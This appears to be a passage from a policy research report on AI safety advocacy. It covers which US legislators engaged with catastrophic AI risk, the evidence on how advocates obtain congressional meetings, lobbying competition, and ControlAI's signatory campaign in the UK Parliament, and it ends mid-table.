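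These actions vary widely as evidence of interest in catastrophic risk. Sanders committed to halting the most advanced AI work. Nathaniel Moran sponsored a bill about keeping AI under human control but also wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Luna's call for a special session is the weakest evidence because it concerned the country's future with AI in general.

Cruz's position is less clear. In the same week he called AI's dangers scary, he shared social media posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. His office might agree with an advocate about biological weapons and still suspect the advocate's funders.

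In June, Obernolte and Lieu joined the Democrat Sam Liccardo of California and the Republican Scott Franklin of Florida in a letter to the Commerce Department. They asked it to explain the export controls it had imposed on two Anthropic models, according to Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The four were questioning a government restriction, so their joint action should not be counted as support for safety rules.

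### Counting the signatories of Beyer's letter

On 15 September Beyer and nine colleagues wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. They asked the House to take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency, and described the recent incidents as warning shots before "true catastrophes". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists all ten signers. The seven Democrats were Beyer, Trahan, Lieu, Jacobs, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Veronica Escobar of Texas. The three Republicans were Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

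Democrats supplied 70% of the letter's signatures, although each party held about half of the 435 House seats. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP faces growing legislative backlog ahead of midterms* called the Republican majority "razor-thin." A letter that matched the House would have had about five signatories from each party. Roughly 3.3% of House Democrats and 1.4% of House Republicans signed, so a Democrat was more than twice as likely to sign.

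Ten signatories are too few to support much of a conclusion. Ten members drawn at random from an evenly divided House would include at least seven Democrats about 17% of the time. Beyer's office also chose whom to approach, so the signatories were not a random sample. He may have asked many Republicans and persuaded three, or asked three whom he already knew.

Judging by the names, he relied on people he knew. Beyer, Obernolte, Lieu, Franklin, Jacobs and Foushee had all served on the House AI task force that Johnson and Jeffries created in February 2024. Obernolte and Lieu led it, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's announcement (2024). It had twelve members from each party, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). Two years after it began, these six were most of the signatories of a cross-party letter. The equal split between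 parties had given a few Republicans both knowledge of AI and Democratic colleagues who might ask for their signatures.

The signatories agreed that Congress should act but disagreed about how. In June, Lieu and Foushee had rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill, saying in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Three months later, all four joined Beyer in signing his letter, which pointed to dozens of existing bills without requiring anyone to choose among them.

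### The Liccardo letter

Only Democrats signed a second letter that month. Liccardo drafted it to ask Johnson to call the House back and keep it in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, broke the news on 11 September and named four signatories: Liccardo, Whitesides, Trahan and Lieu. Solender also reported that members of both parties had proposed such drastic action, but the Republican was Luna, who had separately used social media to call for a special session.

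By 16 September the letter had 107 signatures, all from House Democrats, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). That is about half of the party's members in the House. Other outlets correctly identified the signatories as House Democrats from the start, including NBC Palm Springs in *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

The signatures count as engagement because Liccardo wrote plainly about "catastrophic risk posed by advanced artificial intelligence", but signing was easy for Democrats. The House was about to leave for seven weeks of campaigning, and Liccardo accused Johnson of "shutting down Congress", so a Democrat could sign to attack the Speaker before an election, with or without a view on AI. A Republican would have had to rebuke his own leader, who told CNN that an emergency session would lose the race with China, according to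 CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

An earlier letter also drew signatures only from Democrats. On 10 August, Greg Casar of Texas and Delia Ramirez of Illinois led a request for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reported 19 signatories. The letter said Congress had "completely failed" to respond to the threats from AI, which was hard for a member of the majority to endorse. Beyer wrote to the leaders of both parties and blamed the companies' testing rather than Congress.

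### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The three are co-chairs, and 26 other members joined at the launch. A caucus is an informal, voluntary group with no power to advance bills or compel witnesses. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists loss of control and catastrophic misuse among the dangers that prompted the caucus's creation.

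Counting the co-chairs, the caucus began with 21 Democrats and 8 Republicans. The Republicans were Moran, Obernolte, Ben Cline of Virginia, Mike Flood of Nebraska, Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, and Maloy, Mike Kennedy and Blake Moore, all of Utah. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts seven Republicans among 26 members because she leaves out the co-chairs. The Republican share is 28% with the co-chairs and 27% without them. Franklin and Fitzpatrick, who had signed Beyer's letter, were not on the list.

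California and Utah are overrepresented among the 29 members. Ten represent California, which has 12% of House seats and is home to most of the leading AI companies. Three of Utah's four representatives joined, and Romney had also represented Utah. The announcement doesn't explain the Utah cluster, but members from one state often work together, so a group with one Utah supporter would have reason to ask for an introduction to the others.

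Advocates could gain access through the caucus's plans to endorse bills, put offices in touch with outside experts, and have developers, specialists and officials brief members after an AI incident. The caucus also wants to give members who sit on none of the relevant committees a way to take part. AI companies will have access through the same briefings, and the founders' promise of "targeted" guardrails leaves little room for the strictest proposals. Whitesides rejected what he called a false choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. But Casar, a founding member, was working with Sanders on a bill to ban superintelligence, so members don't necessarily share the caucus's official position.

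The safety caucus's name makes it easy to confuse with two other groups. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, which Beyer also co-chairs, is older and covers AI in general. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, announced an Innovators Caucus in September to represent small AI businesses. Subramanyam later joined the safety caucus.

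The groups and letters had very different party balances:

| Group or letter | Date | Democrats | Republicans | How members came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House AI task force | February 2024 | 12 | 12 | Party leaders appointed them |
| Casar's letter | August 2026 | 19 | 0 | Signed a request to the Speaker |
| Beyer's letter | September 2026 | 7 | 3 | Signed a request to both leaders |
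| Liccardo's letter | September 2026 | 107 | 0 | Signed a request to the Speaker |
| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | November 2026 | 21 | 8 | Joined after the election |

Republicans signed only when the letter did not single out their own leadership. Three letters are too few to show more than a pattern, and Democrats organised all of them. Still, the pattern suggests that how many Republicans sign a letter depends partly on its wording and addressee, not just on their views about AI.

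### Why these members

Committee work poorly explains the pattern in the table, even though members who handle technology bills will hear more about AI. Fewer than half of the fifteen members active in 2026 sat on the committees with the most direct authority over AI companies (Commerce in the Senate, and Energy and Commerce or Science in the House). Nathaniel Moran and Beyer sat on Ways and Means, which writes tax law, though Beyer had earlier spent eight years on the Science Committee, according to a biography from his office. A committee seat matters more after a member takes up the issue, because Cruz could schedule a vote on an AI bill in 2026 and Sanders could not.

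Technical training is more closely linked to engagement in the House than in the Senate. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI, Lieu studied computer science, Foster worked as a physicist, and Beyer enrolled in a machine learning degree. Four of the ten House members in the table is a high proportion for a legislature with very few scientists. Engagement can also lead to training, as with Beyer, who began his studies partly to help with his work on AI in Congress. None of the nine senators in the table has a comparable background, so legislators without technical training are still worth approaching.

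The senators are more alike in their distrust of large technology companies. Hawley wrote a book called *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, Klobuchar sponsored antitrust bills against the largest platforms, and Sanders has criticized corporate power for decades. AI safety gives them a new reason to regulate companies they already wanted to regulate.

This explanation often fails in the House. Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that monitors corporate influence on government, complained to Jeffries that Lieu and Zoe Lofgren of California had been prominent opponents of bills to rein in the industry. Both joined the safety caucus. In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), critics urged five House Democrats to disavow the support of Leading the Future, a super PAC that is funded by the AI industry and may spend unlimited sums on elections. Seven months later, four of the five (Liccardo, Subramanyam,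 Yvette Clarke of New York and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey) became founding members of the caucus. An advocate who opened a meeting in one of these offices by attacking technology companies could easily lose a potential ally.

Electoral safety is the hardest explanation to judge. None of the five senators who acted in 2026 faced a Senate election that year, since voters had re-elected Blumenthal in 2022 and the other four in 2024. But about two-thirds of senators aren't up for election in any election year, so five senators chosen at random would all be free of one roughly one time in eight. In the House, Nathaniel Moran represents a heavily Republican part of East Texas, while Fitzpatrick's district outside Philadelphia is closely divided and Whitesides won his seat by less than three points in 2024.

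Many Republicans are in more danger from a primary than from a general election, especially when the president has called fears of AI a hoax. Maloy won her 2024 primary by fewer than 200 votes and still joined the caucus, but she did so after the 2026 elections were over. Nearly all of that year's primaries had also finished before Beyer sent his letter. Timing may therefore matter more than the safety of a seat, and a Republican who declines to sign something in the spring could be worth asking again in November.

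All of these tests are flawed because they look only at members who acted. Congress has other critics of technology companies and many other members with safe seats, and most of them did nothing that would put them in the table. A study that compared members who acted with those who didn't could show which traits predict engagement.

### What changes in January 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, and a 56 to 44 Democratic majority in the Senate. Republicans will have lost at least 40 House seats, so any list of Republican contacts from 2026 will include people who are no longer in Congress. The caucus's founding list has the same problem, because members of the outgoing Congress drew it up. Advocates should check each name against the certified results.

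Two departures from the Senate could matter. Thom Tillis, the North Carolina Republican who rejected the word "hoax", did not run for re-election. Klobuchar ran for governor of Minnesota and will have to leave the Senate if she takes office. She was the lead author of a bill that both Cruz and the Republican leader had discussed with her.

More members will change roles than leave. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Hawley will lose the subcommittee he was using to investigate OpenAI. Ranking members usually become chairs when their party wins a majority, which puts Sanders in line to chair a committee. In the House, Zoe Lofgren is the ranking member on Science and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the ranking member on Energy and Commerce (Lofgren, 2025). Lofgren joined the safety caucus at its launch but Pallone did not, although his committee has more power over AI companies.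 His staff may be the most important people in the House whom safety advocates have yet to win over.

### How public acts differ from private meetings

A member of Congress whose public record makes them look like an ally may have private doubts. One Democratic ranking member, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Yet the member supported a select committee on AI, because then the member's own staff wouldn't have to learn the subject.

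Republicans' public acts probably understate their interest in catastrophic risk. A Republican office that takes several meetings with safety advocates has good reason to keep quiet about them while the president and the Speaker oppose new rules. Advocates may therefore find more interest in private, although they have an incentive to describe polite conversations as interest.

Many of the acts also had little to do with advocates. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times article, thought that most politicians were hearing directly from an AI researcher for the first time that September. This was only his impression, and some advocacy groups had briefed offices well before then. Still, a member who read Coxon's post and signed Liccardo's letter the next week may never have met anyone from a safety group. Advocates can use the table to identify offices that are likely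 to be receptive, but it is weak evidence of which offices advocates had already reached.

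## Getting a first meeting

An AI safety advocate who asks a congressional office for a meeting has a fair chance of getting one, but usually with a junior employee. In the best experiment on these requests, constituents got a meeting with 43% of House offices after one or two emails, but the member attended in only 2.4%. Campaign donors met more senior people, and lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in more revenue while that senator remained in office. The AI safety groups that lobbied Congress had far fewer staff than industry but reported hundreds of meetings.

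### What an email can get

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, studied meeting requests from CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed the offices of 191 House representatives, all from one party, who had not co-sponsored the bill. It asked each office for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby. The email said the group would be happy to meet the chief of staff, a legislative assistant or the district director if the representative was busy.

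The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts, then randomly picked one office from each set. In its emails, CREDO described the prospective attendees as "active political donors" to these 64 offices and as "concerned constituents" to the other 127. All the prospective attendees had given money to political campaigns, but neither email said which politicians had received it.

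The table shows the most senior person each office provided.

| Most senior person at the meeting | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Washington legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
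| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Mentioning donations had a large effect on who came to the meeting. A legislative director or someone more senior attended at 18.8% of the offices that were told about the donations, compared with 5.5% of the others. If mentioning donations made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 200 experiments. The result for members is less certain (p = 0.07) because only eight attended, three with constituents and five with donors. The share of offices that gave any meeting differed by only five percentage points, which could easily be chance.

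Kalla and Broockman randomised what the offices knew about attendees' donations, not who donated. Some offices may have hoped for a donation, and others may have taken the donor label as a sign that CREDO cared strongly about the bill. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one, a group with no donors among its members has one less way to reach senior staff.

The 127 offices that were told only about constituents best show what an ordinary meeting request achieves. A quarter of them provided a legislative assistant from Washington or the head of the district office. Meeting one of these staff members is useful for an AI safety advocate because a legislative assistant usually covers technology, while other district staff rarely work on policy.

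Everyone in the experiment was a constituent, so these figures don't show that being one helps. They may also be too high for a group that wants to meet both parties. CREDO's email offered to explain why the representative's "base" wanted him to support the bill, so CREDO was probably writing to politicians on its own side. But to treat every office identically, CREDO sent at most two emails and never phoned or visited. Kalla and Broockman thought a normal campaign would have secured more meetings.

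An AI safety group could easily copy the constituent email wherever it has a dozen willing supporters. Copying the donor email would be riskier, because Ted Cruz and others already ask who pays for AI safety advocacy, and a group that advertised its members' donations would draw more of those questions.

### Lobbyists who know the member

Many lobbyists used to work in Congress, and they often say that clients hire them for their knowledge of policy and procedure. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) tested this claim and found that the revenue of lobbyists who had been Senate aides fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so the fall suggests that clients had been paying for their connection to the senator.

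Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied people at lobbying firms from 1998 to 2008, including 88 who had worked for senators who left office. They compared each of the 88 with lobbyists whose former employers, from the same party and chamber, were still in Congress. The former aides' revenue had not been falling before the senator left, but it dropped within six months of the departure and was still about 20% lower three years later. The median former aide lost about $182,000 a year. That figure exceeds any loss of salary because it includes the full value of every contract the lobbyist worked on.

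Connections to more powerful politicians were worth more. Former aides lost 36% when a departing senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% when the senator had sat on Appropriations. Connections to House members had no clear effect on average, but former aides to members of Ways and Means, the House tax committee, lost 35%. The departure of a politician who had sat on none of the main budget committees made no detectable difference.

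The researchers used revenue as an indirect measure of access and did not count meetings. They also left out lobbyists who work directly for a company or campaign group, as most AI safety lobbyists do. Still, the result gives an advocacy group that hires someone for her contacts a reason to check which of them still work in Congress. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, dozens of House Republicans will have left, and their former aides will have lost much of whatever advantage they had.

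*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) compared the value of lobbyists' connections with that of their expertise. It used records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008 and treated a campaign contribution from a lobbyist to a politician as a sign that the two knew each other. When politicians changed committees, the lobbyists who had given to them tended to change subjects too. If a politician moved from health to defence, for example, a connected health lobbyist became more likely to take on defence work. A lobbyist who sold only expertise would have had no reason to follow the politician. The effect was small for any one pair, with a connection predicting between 0.03 and 0.12 more new subjects in common, depending on which other factors were controlled for.

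Most of the lobbyists connected to a politician came from the politician's own party, but specialists were more likely than generalists to come from the other party. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that politicians who want good information have reason to listen to experts with different biases. Of these studies, this one comes closest to addressing access across party lines, and its finding favours AI safety groups, which can usually offer more technical knowledge than political contacts. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and a contribution doesn't prove that two people met.

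Clients paid for connections more consistently than for expertise. Lobbyists associated with a party earned more when that party held power. Specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their subject, apparently because lobbyists from other fields started working on it too.

### Allies or undecided members

An advocate with a small staff also has to choose whom to approach first. Hojnacki and Kimball (1998), in *Organized Interests and the Decision of Whom to Lobby in Congress*, found that groups lobbying House committees gave priority to members who already agreed with them. An ally on the committee can change the text of a bill and win over colleagues, so the group doesn't have to persuade each of them itself. Groups with more resources also lobbied undecided members and opponents.

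The observation that groups mostly lobby their allies describes what groups do, which isn't necessarily what works best. It is also little evidence of how willing other offices are to meet, since a group that asks only its allies for meetings won't find out. Later researchers built on the same observation in the theory of legislative subsidy, which treats lobbying mainly as help for legislators who already agree.

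The 29 founding members of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus are an obvious first list of allies for an AI safety group to approach, but 21 of them are Democrats. A group that worked through the list would have mostly Democratic contacts to introduce it to other offices, even if it had no preference between the parties. To avoid this, a small group has to spend some of its limited time on Republicans who have not taken a position.

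Many offices in both parties may be neither allies nor opponents of AI safety advocates. Before 2026, the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress directly, found it "startling" how many staffers had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. With these staffers, the group had to use the first meeting to introduce the subject before it could ask for anything.

### The Center for AI Policy

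The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It wanted Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI models, with a government office that could block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. As a 501(c)(4), it could lobby without limit. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for donations that also described the group's methods and results in unusual detail. He reported that the group, which averaged about six full-time staff, had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years.

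The group's lobbyists asked for half an hour with the staffer who handled AI and tried to come back about once a quarter. It found new contacts in several other ways:

- It held expert panels on subjects that staffers already followed, such as AI in music, education or national security.
- It ran happy hours where staffers could talk to AI researchers.
- It published op-eds and policy papers, which Green-Lowe thought made staffers more willing to accept a meeting.
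- In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. Representative Bill Foster, the Illinois physicist, spent half an hour at the exhibits.

Green-Lowe accepted that getting a meeting proves little. He wrote that even the most unwelcome groups can usually get one or two with a junior staffer, because refusing would cause more trouble than a polite half-hour. As stronger evidence, he cited repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, offices that asked his group for advice, and three offices that accepted its edits to their bills, none of which passed. Outsiders can't confirm the claim because he did not name the offices. He thought naming them would seriously breach Washington norms.

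Judging by his figures, the group also seems to have had to spread itself thin. Two lobbyists covered 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. If they had met the same people every quarter since the group began, 406 meetings would have covered only about 50 people. Green-Lowe wrote that the group met most of the staffers responsible for AI policy in both chambers. That is possible if few staffers handled AI policy or if meetings became more frequent as the group grew, but the total number of meetings is not enough to confirm it.

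Besides weighing the group's arguments, staffers often asked what other organisations thought of a proposal, since few offices want to support a bill that can't pass. They also asked which part of the public the group represented. When the group employed nobody to recruit volunteers or talk to other interest groups, it had no persuasive answer and lost credibility. Green-Lowe therefore argued that he could not save money by keeping the lobbyists and dismissing everyone else.

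As is usual in Washington, the group hired people who had worked for members of Congress. One member of its government relations team had been legislative director to John Mica, a Florida Republican, and another had advised Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, so the group had experience with both parties. But Mica had left the House in 2017 and Eshoo left in January 2025. Based on the findings of Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, the connections to the two members themselves were probably of little use by the time of the appeal. The team may still have known staffers who had moved to other offices.

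With ten employees, the group needed at least $1.6 million a year, more than 90% of it for staff. At its average rate of meetings, that comes to about $7,500 per meeting. The actual cost per meeting was lower, because the group had been smaller for most of its existence and its staff also wrote model legislation, organised events and talked to journalists.

In 2024 several donors wrote the group six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half, and eight funders and donors turned it down or didn't reply, including Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work. Green-Lowe wrote that some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the group was a poor use of money. By May it had about $150,000 left, and he warned that it would have to close within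 30 days unless it received more donations.

The group's access was already at risk, whether or not its appeal for money succeeded, because Green-Lowe was encouraging employees to look for other jobs. A legislative staffer who has met one lobbyist several times has no obligation to meet the replacement. Green-Lowe also thought that a sudden closure would make it harder for later advocates to be heard. He was asking for money, so he had an obvious reason to say this, but legislative offices do remember which groups failed to follow up.

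### ControlAI in Washington

ControlAI reports having given 100 or more congressional briefings. It began them in mid-2025, around when the Center for AI Policy was running out of money.

ControlAI also reports helping citizens send over 195,000 messages asking their representatives to support a ban on superintelligence. If each person wrote to their US House member and both senators, 65,000 people could have sent them all. That is still far more people than any group could bring to meetings, but staffers know that a message through a campaign website takes only a minute to send. CREDO's emails asked for a conversation, in person or by phone, with about a dozen supporters, so the 43% in that experiment doesn't measure what messages like ControlAI's achieve.

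The two groups report different reactions to proposals to ban superintelligence research. Green-Lowe wrote that when his group raised a ban or pause, staffers responded with "blank stares" and the meeting ended quickly, while proposing mandatory audits got the group invited back. ControlAI asks for such a ban and still reports a steady run of briefings. Both accounts could be accurate. ControlAI's figures combine first and repeat meetings, so they don't show how many offices wanted a second one. ControlAI also arrived later, and after July 2026 the news gave offices more reason to listen. Neither group has published the number of offices that ignored or refused its requests, so nobody can compare their success rates with each other or with CREDO's.

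ControlAI developed its cold outreach method in the UK. The method is harder to use in Congress, because staffers guard members' time more closely and many more organisations compete for it.

### How much competition there is

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes corporate influence, measured that competition in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) by counting the people named in House lobbying disclosures that mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. About 90% of the lobbyists counted for 2025 were named in disclosures that mentioned AI itself.

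| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

Because many of these lobbyists work for several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairings, which rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63), Meta (55), Intuit (51) and Amazon (48). Unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind made up the other 18%, so AI safety groups accounted for only a small part of that share.

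The totals overstate how many people worked mainly on AI. A Chamber lobbyist who worked on taxes all year and once listed an AI bill counts in full. The count also misses AI lobbying reported under broader labels, such as energy infrastructure. The steep rise after 2022 fits Bertrand and colleagues' finding that lobbyists from other fields move in when a subject suddenly becomes important. Less than a third of the corporate pairings involved software and services companies. Hospitals, banks, retailers and film studios also hired lobbyists on AI.

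Industry has the advantage in money as well as numbers. By Green-Lowe's figures, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, about 15 times what his group needed for its entire budget. Industry can also send people whom leaders will make time to meet. Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill in early June 2026. By contrast, 127 requests from constituents in the CREDO experiment produced three meetings with members.

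Altman's access to legislators did not lead to a law. He was promoting a plan for federal oversight, including mandatory review of models, a day after President Trump signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government before release. Asked whether Congress could pass anything that year, Senator Maria Cantwell replied, "It's June." Republican populists such as Josh Hawley didn't want to give AI companies a victory, and many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterms.

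His proposal also shows why an advocate shouldn't treat all 82% as opponents. Companies disagree about AI rules, and some support measures that safety groups want. But an office that hears mostly from companies will hear mostly about rules companies can accept. A safety group is more likely to stand out if it raises issues the others don't, and it can begin with staffers who haven't yet heard about catastrophic risk.

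### Donors and congressional fellows

Politicians and journalists have questioned who funds the safety groups. Green-Lowe complained that early press coverage had treated AI safety as a naive or corrupt project of self-interested billionaires. He credited his group's work with journalists for moving coverage towards its proposals. But a government relations specialist who commented on his appeal thought opponents had effectively tied safety groups to their funders, which made it riskier for prominent donors to support work on federal policy. The specialist did not know whether this had affected any decision about the Center for AI Policy.

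Another commenter suspected the reverse problem, that many large funders of AI safety may avoid groups that could really slow AI development because the funders or their friends have investments in AI companies. This commenter wasn't confident either, and noted that Jaan Tallinn had given money to the group despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

The sharpest dispute over donors concerns fellowships, which place specialists in congressional offices, usually for about a year and often paid by an outside organisation. Scientific societies have run them since the 1970s. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with substantial funding from Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said this gave donors who worry about catastrophic risk too much influence over AI policy. Horizon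 replied that it is independent of its funders and does not direct its fellows' policy work.

In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped fund a similar program, in which the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI fellows in Senate offices. Objections to donors paying for congressional expertise therefore apply to these companies too, unless critics object only to what the donors believe.

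Horizon's reply addresses the charge that funders give fellows instructions, but not the charge that funders influence Congress by choosing which expertise to subsidise. A programme can give its fellows no instructions and still increase the number of staffers who take catastrophic risk seriously. Congressional offices have some protection because they choose whether to accept a fellow and they supervise the fellow's work. But they have few other ways to get technical help, because they can't match AI companies' salaries.

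A fellow can make a first meeting easier to get because they already understand the risk and need less persuading that the subject deserves half an hour. An advocate should still approach a fellow through the same channels as any other staffer and be open about who funds the group. If a private connection later became public, it could embarrass the fellow and the member, and other offices would have a reason to turn the advocate away.

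## The ControlAI campaign in the UK Parliament

Between late 2024 and May 2026, ControlAI persuaded 125 UK legislators to sign a statement that mentions the risk of human extinction from AI. The group had no contacts in Parliament when it began. Its signatories came from at least nine parties, but in the House of Commons the Greens, Plaid Cymru and the Scottish National Party (SNP) signed at far higher rates than Labour, the Conservatives or the Liberal Democrats. Some signatories then raised superintelligence in debates or proposed changes to the law. None of these proposals had become law by September 2026.

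### From a cold email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, first looked for members who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began emailing others without an introduction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't answer, since people in a busy office often deal with whatever is at the top of the inbox. She writes that nobody got angry and some people thanked her.

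Briefings took about 45 minutes, usually with two ControlAI employees present. García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so a clear explanation was useful to the MPs. According to the theory of legislative subsidy, lobbyists give this kind of help to allies, but ControlAI gave it to people who had not yet taken a side.

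García Martínez asked each parliamentarian to sign the campaign statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. According to the statement, Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It describes specialised AI as useful but says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Its signatories ask the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

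Several staffers and MPs who saw the statement early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The statement's wording may have made signing easier than they expected. Signatories endorse its claim about security, but on extinction they only repeat what experts have said. The promise of regulation it mentions came from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs could sign without departing from party policy, and opposition MPs could sign to criticise the government for not keeping the promise.

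ControlAI wants a ban, but the statement does not mention one, so signing it does not imply support for a ban. ControlAI discussed a ban with parliamentarians once they knew the subject better.

In a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez divides the campaign into stages. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because they took a public position before their colleagues did. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began to introduce colleagues and meetings became easier to get.

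The published totals fit this account until the end of 2025. ControlAI went from about 25 signatories in mid-May 2025 to more than 100 in December, or roughly 11 a month. It then added only about 25 more by 5 May 2026, or about five a month. Growth may have slowed because the legislators who were easiest to persuade had already signed, and because ControlAI's advisers were spending more time helping existing supporters.

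### How the numbers fit together

ControlAI's totals are easy to confuse because they cover different people, periods and countries.

| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | September 2024 to February 2026 | García Martínez's introductory briefings (126 with a parliamentarian, 14 with staff only) |
| More than 160 | Up to 5 May 2026 | ControlAI's UK meetings, including a briefing for the Prime Minister's office |
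| 125 | Up to 5 May 2026 | Signatories (93 at Westminster, 32 in the devolved legislatures) |
| 120 | Mid-May 2026 | Different names on ControlAI's public list |
| 279 | Up to March 2026 | Lawmakers briefed in all countries |

Andrea gave the last total, which includes countries such as Canada, where the campaign led to parliamentary hearings. The public list is on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page, which names one MP twice. Some signatories may not have agreed to appear there, or ControlAI may have been slow to add them.

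In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. A year later, lgonza put the rate at about 48.5% in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The later rate covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. It excludes anyone who signed without a meeting, for example by email, and anyone who agreed in person before the meeting started.

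These exclusions matter because dividing all 125 signatures by 160 meetings would give a success rate of 78%, which greatly overstates what a briefing achieves. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so the other 47 signatories, more than a third of the total, may have signed without a briefing. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents produced only 5 to 10 signatures, so introductions from colleagues could account for many of the rest.

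The two rates also suggest that ControlAI became more persuasive. If a third of the first 70 meetings and 48.5% of all 160 led to signatures, about 60% of the later meetings did. But some people briefed early may have signed months later, which would raise the second rate without any improvement in the briefings.

Neither rate includes legislators who ignored or refused ControlAI's requests, and people who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI are probably more open to the subject than those who don't reply.

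lgonza also reports that about 8.9% of all parliamentarians signed. With 125 signatories, that implies about 1,400 seats, which is too few. The Commons has 650 members and the Lords about 800. Before the May 2026 elections, the Scottish Parliament had 129, the Northern Ireland Assembly 90 and the Welsh Senedd 60. That makes about 1,730 legislators, of whom 7% signed. The share was a little over 6% at Westminster and 11% in the devolved legislatures. The 8.9% figure may come from counting devolved signatories but dividing by the size of the two Westminster houses alone.

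### Which parties signed

The public list names 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures but does not give their parties. The table groups the MPs by the party they were elected for in the 2024 general election.

| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | Share of all MPs | Signatories | Share of MP signatories | Share of the party's MPs who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 63% | 25 | 57% | 6% |
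| Conservative | 121 | 19% | 3 | 7% | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 11% | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| SNP | 9 | 1% | 5 | 11% | 56% |
| Reform UK | 5 | 1% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Green | 4 | 1% | 4 | 9% | 100% |
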